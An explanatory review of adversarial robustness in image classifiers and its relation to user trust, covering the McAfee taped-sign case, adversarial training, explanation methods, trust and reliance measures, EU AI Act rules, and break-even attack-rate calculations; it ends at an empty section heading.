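# Robustness and user trust in machine-learning systems

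## What robustness and trust mean, and how each is measured

A machine-learning model is robust if it keeps performing well when something disturbs its inputs, such as dirt on a lens, a change of weather, or a person who wants the model to fail. People who depend on a model trust it if they expect it to do what they need when they have something to lose. Many engineers expect robustness to produce trust. Xiong, Buffett and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development*, write that a robust system "can inspire user trust" in its security. Testing that expectation requires measuring both robustness and trust. Researchers have several measures of each, and the choice among them can change the result.

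A classifier that lacks robustness can be misled by a strip of tape on a road sign. The security company McAfee spent 18 months studying attacks on image classifiers, which are models that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of categories. Its researchers tested two 2016 Teslas, whose cameras classified speed-limit signs and could pass the limit to the cruise control. They started with four stickers designed to mislead a classifier, then tried fewer, and found that one piece of black electrical tape about two inches long was enough. The tape extended the middle of the "3" on a 35 mph sign. The camera classified the sign as 85, and the car began to accelerate until the driver braked. Many people who saw the sign did not notice the change.

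McAfee published the work in February 2020, and Fortune (2020) reported that the company saw no serious risk to motorists. A 2020 car with a newer camera did not appear susceptible, though McAfee's testing of it was very limited. The taped sign is an adversarial example, which is an input that someone has altered slightly, often invisibly to people, so that a model gets it wrong.

### Robust to what?

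Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, define robustness as a trained model's capacity to keep its predictions reliable under specified changes in its input. "Specified" is the important word, because a model can withstand one kind of change and fail under another. Gupta and Passerone (2025), in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, separate three kinds for computer vision:

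- Changed conditions. A network that learned from sunny-day images has to work in rain.
- Noise and distortion. A damaged sensor blurs the picture, or the object appears from an odd angle.
- Attack. Someone chooses the disturbance in order to cause an error.

Attacks differ from natural disturbances such as rain because an attacker searches for the model's weakest point. Xiong and colleagues use "robustness" only for resistance to attack, including attacks that steal confidential data as well as those that cause wrong answers. Two papers with "robustness" in the title may therefore study very different problems.

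Image classifiers are usually measured by clean accuracy, the percentage of undisturbed inputs they classify correctly, and robust accuracy, the percentage they still classify correctly under a specified attack. Robust accuracy depends heavily on which attack is used. Gupta and Passerone tested a large network, ConvNeXt-L, on photographs from ten categories, where its clean accuracy was 100%. Accuracy fell to 89.4% under the fast gradient sign method, which calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the model's error, then changes every pixel accordingly in one step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does the same in many small steps, recalculating the directions after each one. With the same limit on how much any pixel could change, PGD reduced accuracy to 8.4%.

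### Training a model to resist attack

The standard defence is adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked inputs so that it learns to resist them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its goal as a single formula, given here in slightly simplified notation:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\; L\big(f_{\theta}(x+\delta),\; y\big)\Big]$$

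In this formula, $x$ is an input such as an image, $y$ is its correct label, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The attacker adds a disturbance $\delta$ to the image, and $f_{\theta}(x+\delta)$ is the model's answer to the altered image. The loss $L$ measures error and grows as that answer gets worse. The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains every disturbance the attacker may use, and in most work on images it allows any change that moves no pixel by more than a small amount, $\epsilon$. The inner maximum is therefore the worst loss an attacker can cause on one image. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ averages this worst loss over all the pairs of images and labels the model may be given, and the outer minimization finds the parameters that make the average as small as possible.

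In practice, engineers alternate between attacking a batch of training images with PGD, which approximates the inner maximum, and adjusting the parameters to reduce the loss on the attacked batch. Against the strongest attacks Mądry and colleagues tried, their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) reports robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 4.8% for an ordinary network and 54.3% for an adversarially trained one, though adversarial training reduced clean accuracy.

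Any protection this gives is limited to the disturbances in $\mathcal{S}$. The tape on McAfee's sign would normally fall outside it, because tape changes a few pixels completely, whereas the usual $\mathcal{S}$ allows only a tiny change to each pixel. A classifier could therefore have high robust accuracy and still misclassify the taped sign. PGD also only approximates the worst case. Certified methods prove that no disturbance within a stated bound can change the answer, but their guarantee doesn't extend beyond that bound either.

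A driver's trust concerns the car as a whole, and the classifier's robust accuracy is also only a partial guide to how the car will behave. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks on four commercial car models, using stickers meant to stop the car from detecting a sign at all. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack and car, 28 had no effect, and the other two worked every time. The original papers had reported success rates averaging 51.6%. One likely reason for the failures is that these cars store a sign once they have detected it and keep it until they have passed it, so the sticker has to work throughout the approach.

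Robustness scores also become outdated, because researchers keep inventing new attacks. Owotogbe and colleagues examined 28 open-source tools for testing robustness and classified only five as active in January 2026, meaning their code had changed within the previous 180 days.

### Stable explanations are a separate matter

Many studies of trust show people an explanation, meaning anything offered as the reason for a model's output. Three methods come up often.

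A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most influenced the model. The simplest version computes how much a slight change to each pixel would change the score of the predicted category.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) explains a model's output for one input without access to the model's internals. It makes many altered copies of the input, such as by hiding patches of a photograph, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple weighted formula that approximates the model near that input, and the weights are the explanation.

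SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, adapts a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It gives each input feature a share of the prediction, equal to the average change in output when that feature is added to the others. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, used such shares to explain predictions of whether a person earned more than $50,000, with one bar for each attribute, such as age or occupation.

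Explanation stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Some papers call this the explanation's robustness, which can be confused with the model's robustness. A model can keep giving the same answer while its saliency map shifts from one part of the image to another. Bhusal and colleagues found that adversarial training can increase one kind of stability while reducing another. After adversarial training, saliency maps changed less when the researchers added random noise to the image, but they became less stable relative to changes in the model's output scores. On small pictures of clothing, this second measure of instability rose from 11.03 to 13.12 for the simplest kind of map. Stability is also distinct from fidelity, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed, because a stable map can be consistently wrong.

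Experimenters could report that "robustness" raised trust after running either of two different experiments. They might compare an ordinary model with an adversarially trained one, which changes both the predictions and the explanations. Or they might smooth the explanation maps after the fact, which leaves the model as vulnerable as before.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Most researchers take their definitions of trust in machines from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of decades of work on pilots, ship crews and factory operators. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The driver of the Tesla can trust the camera in this sense, but someone watching a video of the test can't, because they have nothing at risk.

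Lee and See treat trust as one step in a sequence. Information and experience shape beliefs, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour, such as leaving the cruise control on or accepting a suggested diagnosis. Trustworthiness consists of the machine's properties that would justify trust, including robustness. Robustness can therefore affect reliance only if some sign of it reaches the user and changes a belief, and that change goes on to affect the user's trust, intentions and behaviour.

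Lee and See sort the information that supports trust into three types: performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). They liken performance to what the engineer Thomas Sheridan had earlier called "robustness", which in their account means reliably achieving the operator's goals. This is much broader than resistance to adversarial examples. A model's record of successes and failures is evidence about performance, while a saliency map is meant as evidence about process.

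### Three measures and one example

Researchers measure the attitude of trust with rating scales. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures for the use of generative AI, describes a 12-item Trust in Automation Scale and a three-item short form. Scores on both changed when experimenters varied how trustworthy a system was, and the short form predicted people's intention to rely on it. Many studies use a single question. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) asked participants to rate, on a seven-point scale, whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) asked for a trust rating from 0 to 10 after each of 30 decisions.

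Researchers measure behaviour differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, and in 20 of them the user first answered alone, then saw the model's answer, then gave a final answer. This procedure gives two measures. The agreement percentage is the share of all final answers that match the model's. The switch percentage is the share of cases in which the user changed to the model's answer, counting only cases where the user's first answer differed from it. Zhang and colleagues regard switching as the stricter test because it takes a deliberate act. A few researchers use money instead. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), participants chose how many of 100 points, convertible to cash, to send to an AI that received triple the amount and decided how much to return.

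Suppose a clerk sorts ten blurred photographs of road signs with the help of a classifier. Each sign shows a speed limit of either 35 or 85, and the tenth sign has tape on it.

| Photograph | Clerk's first answer | Classifier's answer | Clerk's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | right | right | right |
| 6 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 7 and 8 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 9 | wrong | right | right |
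| 10 (taped) | right | wrong | wrong |

Afterwards the clerk rates trust in the classifier at 3 out of 10, which looks like distrust. Eight of the ten final answers match the classifier's (all except 7 and 8), so the agreement percentage is 80%, which looks like strong reliance. The clerk's first answer differed from the classifier's on photographs 7 to 10, and the clerk switched to the classifier's answer on two of them, so the switch percentage is 50%. Agreement is high mainly because six of the clerk's first answers already matched the classifier's, so a clerk who ignored it would still have scored 60%.

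None of the three numbers measures whether the clerk relied on the classifier at the right moments. The clerk finished with six right answers, as many as without help, even though the classifier was right on eight photographs and the clerk's final answers matched the classifier's on eight. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore split the disagreements by whether the model was right. Over-reliance is the share of the model's wrong answers that the user switches to, here one of one. Under-reliance is the share of its right answers that the user refuses, here two of three. These definitions are still unsettled. Raees and Papangelis show that an older definition would also count photograph 6 as over-reliance, since the clerk ended up with the classifier's wrong answer, while a newer one leaves it out because the clerk never had to choose.

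The choice of measure has changed the findings of experiments. Zhang and colleagues compared 27 people who saw nothing extra, the model's confidence, or an explanation. What people saw significantly affected switching (p = 0.028, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance) but not agreement (p = 0.537). In 2023 Lu, Li and colleagues found the reverse in *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making*. They attacked a bird classifier while 225 people used it, and compared attacks on pictures that people found easy with attacks on random pictures. Attacks on the easy pictures lowered later agreement more (p = 0.031) and trust ratings marginally more (p = 0.07), but the difference in switching was not significant. Agreement is less noisy because it is based on every decision, while switching is based on only a few, but agreement also includes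 all the cases in which nobody had to change their mind. Studies that report only one of the two measures are hard to compare.

### Calibrated trust, and why ratings and behaviour part

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities. In their example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust is trust that falls short of the system's capabilities, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

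Lee and See add two requirements for trust that matter for robustness. Resolution is how sharply a person's trust varies with a system's capability. Bhusal and colleagues' two networks had robust accuracies of 4.8% and 54.3%, so trusting them about equally under attack would show poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to particular functions and moments. A driver whose trust was highly specific would trust the sign camera in clear weather and doubt it in front of a defaced sign. By the same standard, a user who will never meet an attacker has no reason to trust the adversarially trained network more than the ordinary one.

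A perfectly calibrated clerk would have switched to the classifier's answer on photographs 7, 8 and 9 and kept their own answer on the taped sign. They would have had nine right answers, an agreement percentage of 90% and a switch percentage of 75%. To score higher on either measure, they would have had to accept the classifier's wrong answer on the taped sign.

Trust ratings help predict what people will do. When Srinivasan and Thomason gave doctors a simulated diagnostic assistant, the doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. At low trust they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, against 40% otherwise. But the ratings are imperfect predictors, for reasons Lee and See describe. An operator may trust a system but lack the time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect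 behaviour. The clerk who gave the classifier 3 out of 10 may have switched twice because they doubted their own reading of a blurred photograph even more than they doubted the classifier.

People can also rely on a system they distrust because they need it. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students reported low trust in AI but relied on it heavily, and they seldom turned to human experts even though they trusted them. One explained, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option."

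## Three views on whether robustness earns trust

Researchers disagree about whether making a model more robust leads people to trust it more. Many security engineers expect it to, because attacks cause failures that destroy trust. Other researchers think users judge a system by what they can see, such as its apparent accuracy, its fluency and the plausibility of its explanations, and that robustness is mostly invisible to them. Some philosophers and computer scientists object to treating greater trust as the goal. They think trust is worth having only when a system deserves it, so designers should want people to trust a robust model more and a fragile one less.

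### Robustness earns trust

The argument has three steps: attacks and changed conditions make models fail, people who see a system fail trust it less, and people who distrust a system don't adopt it. If all three hold, a company that wants people to use its model has to make it robust.

Xiong and colleagues, whose survey combines security engineering with research on users, argue that trust can in turn make a system more secure, because it helps users respond properly to an attack. For example, a car might detect an attack and warn the driver, but the warning doesn't help if the driver ignores or overrides it.

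Xiong and colleagues' evidence is mostly about adoption. A review of why older people reject assistive technology found that privacy was the top concern, followed by trust. In a study of internet-connected health care, users trusted the system more when they believed they controlled who could see their data. Neither compares a model that resists attacks with one that doesn't. Xiong and colleagues report that they found no research on how people react during an attack on a vehicle they are riding in, and no suitable scale for measuring trust in autonomous vehicles. In 2021, then, there was very little direct evidence that attacks reduce trust, at least for cars. Later experiments, such as Lu and colleagues' attacks on a bird classifier, have tested whether they do.

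The argument that robustness earns trust is easier to make for disturbances that involve no attacker. Emaminejad and Akhavian (2021), in *Trustworthy AI and Robotics and the Implications for the AEC Industry*, reviewed 484 publications on trust in AI and robots and on the use of AI in architecture, engineering and construction. They treat robustness, meaning consistent performance in different situations, as one of eight dimensions of trust. Building sites change constantly, so a robot that can't adapt will soon fail in front of the people who work beside it. Those people will have formed expectations of the robot, and disappointing them has a large effect on trust, even if they don't know what an adversarial example is.

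Critics reply that researchers have mostly assumed that robustness earns trust. *Contextual Trust* argues that work on explainable AI treats explainability, transparency, fairness and robustness as qualities that produce trust, without establishing what trust is. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023), a review of papers on AI ethics, found little evidence on whether following any of the usual ethical principles changes users' trust.

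Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, examined the best-studied case, the belief that explanations increase trust. They quote a dozen papers that assert it, then list experiments in which explanations had no effect or reduced trust. They suggest three reasons, and each has a counterpart for robustness:

- The user may already trust the system completely. A driver who has never imagined that tape could fool a camera has no doubts for robustness to remove.
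- The information may reveal a problem. A robust accuracy of 54% is a good result for an image classifier under attack, but a user who reads the number may be alarmed.
- The user may not understand the information, or may have no way to use it to judge the system.

Even if failures under attack reduce trust, preventing them increases trust only among people who would otherwise have seen or heard of one. The argument's last step, that people who distrust a system won't adopt it, also doesn't hold for everyone, since the students relied on AI despite distrusting it.

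### What European rules claim

Regulators also link robustness to trust, though they usually make a weaker claim than the engineers do. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published guidelines for trustworthy AI. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi and Miller, 2020) lists their seven requirements, including "technical robustness and safety", which covers resilience to attack, fallback plans, accuracy, reliability and reproducibility. These are conditions for deserving trust, and a system could meet them all without any user noticing. IZEW, an ethics centre at the University of Tübingen, found the same emphasis across AI guidelines, which link trustworthiness to robustness and many other properties but cover people's trust in machines less.

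Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, and to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their outputs. Where appropriate, companies must take measures against adversarial examples, which the article names, and against corrupted training data.

The word "trust" doesn't appear in Article 15, but the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the Act, lists promoting "the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy AI" as one aim of the whole Act. It lists poor robustness separately, among the risks that the requirements address. In an earlier text on the amendment, published by the Council of the EU, the purpose of the robustness rules and related requirements is to make AI systems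 "safe, transparent, and reliable". European lawmakers therefore require robustness for the sake of safety and hope that people will adopt the resulting systems, which could be safer even if users never notice the difference.

Nobody can observe how Article 15 affects trust, because it doesn't apply yet. The amending regulation postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, mainly because technical standards were late. For systems classed as high-risk because of their use, the date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For those that fall under EU product-safety law, it is now 2 August 2028. Older systems will be largely exempt. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system classed as high-risk because of its use and already on the market by 2 December 2027 has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it later, though systems intended for public authorities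 must comply by August 2030. For years after the rules begin to apply, users will therefore encounter some high-risk systems that satisfy Article 15 and others that never had to.

### Users respond to what they can see

People who doubt that robustness earns trust start from Lee and See's point that information must reach users before it can change their trust. Hoppe (2024), in *Challenges for trustworthy autonomous vehicles*, describes how engineers define trustworthiness as measurable technical parameters, while social scientists find that trust depends heavily on each person's assessment of a vehicle's abilities, benevolence and integrity. Because these are different things, engineers can improve a parameter without changing anyone's assessment of the vehicle.

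Much of what changes users' assessment of a system has little to do with the model. Kästner and colleagues list marketing, prior beliefs, experience with similar systems and the attitudes of friends. Emaminejad and Akhavian cite research in which people associated a male voice with technical tasks and a female voice with household ones. Jacovi and Miller cite a case in which an interface increased doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly improving their accuracy. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (2020) cites a study that found little difference in trust between real explanations and placebos.

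Robustness may even reduce trust, because adversarial training usually costs some clean accuracy, which users can see. Suppose an attacker alters a share $q$ of a model's inputs. If the model's clean accuracy is $c$ and its robust accuracy is $r$, the accuracy that a user can observe is

$$A = (1-q)\,c + q\,r$$

Suppose a fragile network has a clean accuracy of 95% and a robust accuracy of 5%, while a robust network has 87% and 54%. The robust accuracies are close to those Bhusal and colleagues reported, and the clean accuracies are assumed. If an attacker alters one input in a thousand, the fragile network is correct 94.9% of the time and the robust one 87.0%. The robust network is more accurate only when the attacker alters more than about 14% of the inputs. A user who judges the networks by how often they are correct would normally prefer the fragile one, and would be right to do so unless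 errors under attack do much more harm than other errors.

Defenders of robustness can answer that failures under disturbance are often more damaging to trust than ordinary errors. Misreading ten blurred signs annoys a driver, but a single misreading that makes the car accelerate towards 85 in a 35 zone gives the driver a reason never to use the camera again. Disturbances are also more common than the opposing calculation assumes. Attacks may be rare, but rain, dirt and unfamiliar building sites are common, so users have many chances to see how a model handles them.

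Jacovi and Miller note that an expert who has examined a model can also give other people grounds to trust it, much as a medical degree gives patients grounds to trust a doctor they have never seen at work. Users then rely on the expert's word, which is informative only if the expert tested the model well.

### The aim is warranted trust

Kästner and colleagues distinguish two reasons for wanting people to trust a system. A company may want more customers, whether or not its product works, while a society may want people to benefit from reliable technology, which requires their trust to be appropriate. For the second purpose, it isn't enough to ask whether robustness raises trust, since an increase could be good or bad.

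Jacovi and Miller give the most exact account of appropriate trust. Like Lee and See, they hold that trust requires risk. They add that trusting a model always means trusting it to keep some contract, which is a specific behaviour the person expects. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. Resisting attacks and protecting privacy are separate contracts, so a person can reasonably trust a model on the first and distrust it on the second.

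On this account, trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that engineers could change the person's trust by changing the model's ability to meet the contract. Otherwise it is unwarranted. Suppose a user trusts a model because it has a polished interface. Good models often have polished interfaces, since a large budget pays for both. But if someone made the model's predictions worse, the interface would look the same and the user would trust the model as much as before. The user's trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the model is excellent. The same is true of a driver who trusts a tape-resistant sign camera because of its elegant display, although the camera may never fail.

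The definition leads to a test with three steps:

1. Measure how much people trust the model.
2. Change how trustworthy the model really is, for example by making its predictions worse.
3. Measure trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

*Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) makes the middle step a requirement for every experiment on trust. A finding that one kind of explanation produces more trust than another is meaningless unless the experimenters know how trustworthy the model was. A good explanation should lower trust in a model that is worse than its users believe. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) points out that authors who connect explanations with increased trust consider only the use of explanations to identify correct predictions, when explanations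 can also expose wrong ones.

Jacovi and Miller add that participants need something at stake. They examined seven collections of language tasks that researchers commonly use to study explanations, and judged that only two or three involved enough effort and risk to make a question about trust meaningful.

Running the test on robustness is hard because replacing an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one lowers robustness but usually raises clean accuracy. If trust then goes up, participants may be responding to the higher accuracy on ordinary inputs. Experimenters would need two networks with similar clean accuracy, or would have to measure trust separately for ordinary and attacked inputs. Participants would also have to see some attacked inputs, or some evidence about them.

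Adversarial examples also make warranted trust harder to achieve. Jacovi and Miller argue that a model can deserve some trust even when it does no better than chance overall, provided that users can tell when it is likely to be right. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions about loans and is right for 90% of applicants under 40 and 10% of those over 40. If the groups are the same size, its accuracy is 50%. A loan officer who knows the pattern can accept its answers for the younger group, reverse them for the older one, and be right 90% of the time. Users need a visible sign of when the model is likely to be right. An attacker who alters an image too slightly for people to notice removes that sign, so users can't learn to trust the model on clean images only.

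### Where warranted trust could come from

Jacovi and Miller describe two sources of trust. Intrinsic trust comes from understanding how the model reaches its answers and finding that this matches one's own idea of good reasoning. Extrinsic trust comes from the model's behaviour, whether in tests, in use or in an expert's assessment. Both have limits when it comes to robustness. A layperson may not know what sound image recognition would look like, and so can't judge even an accurate explanation of how a model does it. Extrinsic trust depends on the quality of the tests behind it, and robustness tests have a poor record. Xiong and colleagues describe a retest of more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers that had claimed robustness. Under a more varied set of attacks, most of the tests gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and several defences broke. Anyone who relied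 on the published scores would have trusted many of those models too much.

Kästner and colleagues define a system as trustworthy to a particular person in a particular context if it works properly there and the person would be justified in believing so. A new cancer detector might be trustworthy to the engineer who understands how it works but not to an oncologist who doesn't. Jacovi and Miller would call the detector trustworthy in both cases, because it can do its job. On their definition, a company that has trained its model to resist attacks has already made it more trustworthy with respect to a contract to resist attacks, whereas Kästner and colleagues' definition also requires the company to give each kind of user good grounds to believe that the model resists them.

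Kästner and colleagues offer three reasons for designers to pursue trustworthiness before trust. Designers have far more control over how a system works than over users' preconceptions. A court that uses a biased system to assess defendants will do more harm than one that uses a sound system, whether or not the judges trust the system. And users tend to lose trust in a system that works badly when it fails, while they may come to trust one that works well through experience. The last reason is close to the engineers' view, but Kästner and colleagues predict only that trust may grow over time, and only from users' own experiences.

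An engineer could reply that a trustworthy system protects nobody if people refuse to use it. For example, a clerk who rejects a robust classifier's correct answers doesn't benefit from its robustness. Kästner and colleagues partly concede this. They want systems to be both trustworthy and trusted, but accept that trustworthiness doesn't guarantee trust and that researchers still can't reliably measure trustworthiness.

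### What robustness can cost

Trustworthiness also has several parts, and improving one can damage another. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, examined five of them: fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and the ability to express uncertainty. For every pair, Cresswell found cases of harm in both directions. Adversarial training, besides reducing clean accuracy, can have these costs:

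- Fairness. The gap in accuracy between the classes that a model handles well and those it handles badly can widen.
- Privacy. Individual training examples can gain more influence over the model, which helps an attacker work out whether a given person's record was in the training data. Researchers who tested six defences against adversarial examples found that all six made this kind of attack more successful.
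- Explanations. Adversarially trained image models often rely on features that people find easier to interpret, but with other kinds of data the training can reduce the fidelity of explanations.
- Uncertainty. Some systems give a set of possible answers, large enough to include the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time. Adversarial training can make the sets larger, and so less useful, even for undisturbed inputs.

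Protecting privacy can also weaken robustness. The standard method for keeping training data private adds noise during training and tends to produce models that are easier to attack.

Cresswell set out to find negative interactions and says that positive ones exist too. The catalogue therefore shows that negative interactions can occur, but not how large their effects usually are. Cresswell advises developers to measure these effects and accept the small ones. Some readers may object that accuracy matters most, since nobody benefits from a fair and robust model that gives wrong answers. Cresswell replies that even a very accurate model may never reach users if it breaks laws on fairness or privacy.

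These trade-offs make it harder to argue that robustness earns trust. A hospital that adopts an adversarially trained model may gain protection from tampered scans but lose some protection for its patients' records. In Jacovi and Miller's terms, the model is more trustworthy to one contract and less to another, so a patient who cares mainly about privacy would be right to trust it less. Users are also likely to notice lower clean accuracy and longer lists of possible answers before they notice any benefit, because resistance to attack is visible only during an attack.

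### Six questions that divide the views

The three views lead to different expectations on six questions:

1. Can users learn from a model's record that it is robust, if they seldom or never see it under attack?
2. Does adversarial training produce explanations that people trust more, and do people trust them for their fidelity or for their appearance?
3. Do explanations help security staff tell when a model is wrong, or do they mainly make staff more confident in it?
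4. Can someone raise or lower users' trust by changing what they see while the model's predictions stay the same?
5. Do labels, certificates and audits tell people something true about robustness that they could not check themselves, or do they work as one more surface cue?
6. Does greater trust in a robust model make people safer, given that people who trust a system may monitor it less, an idea that Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, discuss as "trust as anti-monitoring"?

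## What users learn about robustness from a model's record

Most users never see a model's robustness test results. They see its answers and sometimes find out which ones were wrong. They can learn about robustness from this record only if attacks or other disturbances happen often enough to affect it and users notice the resulting errors.

### How common attacks would have to be

Bhusal and colleagues kept the other training settings identical for their two CIFAR-10 networks. The ordinary one had a clean accuracy of 90.9% and the adversarially trained one 80.5%. Given their robust accuracies of 4.8% and 54.3%, the two networks are right equally often when an attacker alters a share $q$ of the pictures, where

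$$q=\frac{90.9-80.5}{(90.9-80.5)+(54.3-4.8)}=\frac{10.4}{59.9}\approx 0.17$$

When about 17% of inputs are attacked, both networks are right about 76% of the time. When a smaller share is attacked, the less robust network is right more often.

Most users probably encounter attacks far less often than that. With one attack in 1,000 pictures, the ordinary network makes about 92 errors and the adversarially trained one about 195, so a user who counted errors would think the robust network was about twice as bad. When the robust network resists an attack, the user sees only another correct answer.

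People who have seen only a few answers may not notice the loss of clean accuracy. If a user tried each network on a different set of 20 undisturbed pictures, the adversarially trained network would do at least as well as the ordinary one about 23% of the time by chance.

The 17% figure rests on four assumptions:

- Users find out whether each answer was right.
- The attacker picks pictures at random and uses the same attack as in the test. Another attack would change both robust accuracies.
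- Nothing else disturbs the pictures. Rain or blur could favour either network.
- Every error counts equally.

The last assumption matters most. If an error under attack counts $w$ times as much as an ordinary error, the break-even share becomes

$$q=\frac{10.4}{10.4+49.5\,w}$$

It falls to about 2% with $w=10$ and to about 0.2% with $w=100$. So people who think robustness earns trust can accept the calculation and reply that users weigh these errors very heavily.

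The break-even share also depends on how much clean accuracy adversarial training costs. Bhusal and colleagues' figures for three sets of images give very different results:

| Images | Clean accuracy lost (points) | Robust accuracy gained (points) | Break-even attack share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) | 10.0 | 58.2 | 15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.4 | 49.5 | 17% |
| ImageNette (photographs in ten categories) | 25.5 | 10.6 | 71% |

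Cresswell listed this drawback among the harms of adversarial training in 2025, and it still appears in all three of these 2026 comparisons. However, the comparisons used mid-sized networks, and adversarial training can behave differently in larger ones.

### Which errors count against a model

Lu and colleagues' experiment with the bird classifier comes closest to testing how people weigh errors under attack. The 225 participants sorted 26 pictures of birds into nine kinds, classifying each picture before and after seeing the answer of a classifier that was 96% accurate on test pictures. The researchers used PGD to attack five of the first 16 pictures. They left the last ten unaltered and used them to measure reliance, and the classifier got all ten right.

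The researchers chose the five pictures either at random or from those that people were likely to find easy. To identify easy pictures, they asked 179 other people to classify birds without help and treated agreement among them as a sign of confidence. Half of the first 16 pictures were easy by this standard, so random attacks would hit two or three easy pictures on average.

Attacks on easy pictures reduced later agreement more and, marginally, trust, but both effects were small. The choice of pictures accounted for about 2% of the variation between participants in agreement and 1.5% in trust. In a survey after the first 16 pictures, participants who had seen attacks on easy pictures tended to rate the classifier as less competent, less reliable and harder to understand.

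All the groups experienced attacks, so the results can't show how much attacks reduce trust. The attack rate was also very high, at five pictures in 16 (31%), well above the 17% at which the robust CIFAR-10 network starts to look better. Lu and colleagues later designed an algorithm that estimates a user's trust and uses the estimate to time attacks.

Participants were never told the right answer, so they could recognize an error only if they already knew the bird. This may explain why errors on easy pictures do more damage to trust. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people in this position judge a model by how often it agrees with them on cases they feel sure about. When a picture is difficult, they may mistake the model's error for a correction of their own answer.

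People often accept wrong answers when they can't check them. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers gave people AI suggestions on 122 low-confidence questions. Participants adopted the suggestion 77% of the time when the AI was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, so they could tell right suggestions from wrong ones to some extent.

If errors on easy pictures do more damage because people can see them, the difference should shrink when every error is visible. A recent experiment fits that prediction. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten target diagrams alongside an AI tool's attempts to draw them. The tool failed on one, three or five of the diagrams, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on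 new diagrams, where each success would earn them 50 cents.

People bid an average of 27 cents after seeing one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Errors on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than errors on hard ones (23 cents against 25, p = 0.161), although the researchers had expected them to. Errors on easy diagrams did lower people's general expectations of AI slightly more (p = 0.036), so difficulty may matter somewhat. Drawing diagrams is also very different from recognizing birds, and the errors were not caused by attacks. A direct test would repeat the bird experiment and tell half the participants the right answers.

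The bids also changed much less than the tool's record did. Someone who cared only about average winnings, and expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had seen, would have bid 45 cents after one error in ten and 25 cents after five, a drop of 20 cents. The actual drop was six cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, which may have made them less sure that its record would carry over. Lee and See would still call this poor resolution. If people react this weakly to a 40-point difference in success rate, they are unlikely to react to the much smaller difference that robustness makes when attacks are rare.

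An adversarial example often looks normal to a person, so users have a good chance of catching the error when the picture is easy to recognize. This supports the view that errors under attack affect trust more than ordinary ones, at least for tasks that people do well themselves. But the effect depends on the attacker's aims. An attacker who wants users to distrust a model would choose easy pictures, while one who wants them to accept a wrong answer would do better with difficult pictures, where the error might never affect trust.

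### Plausible and implausible errors

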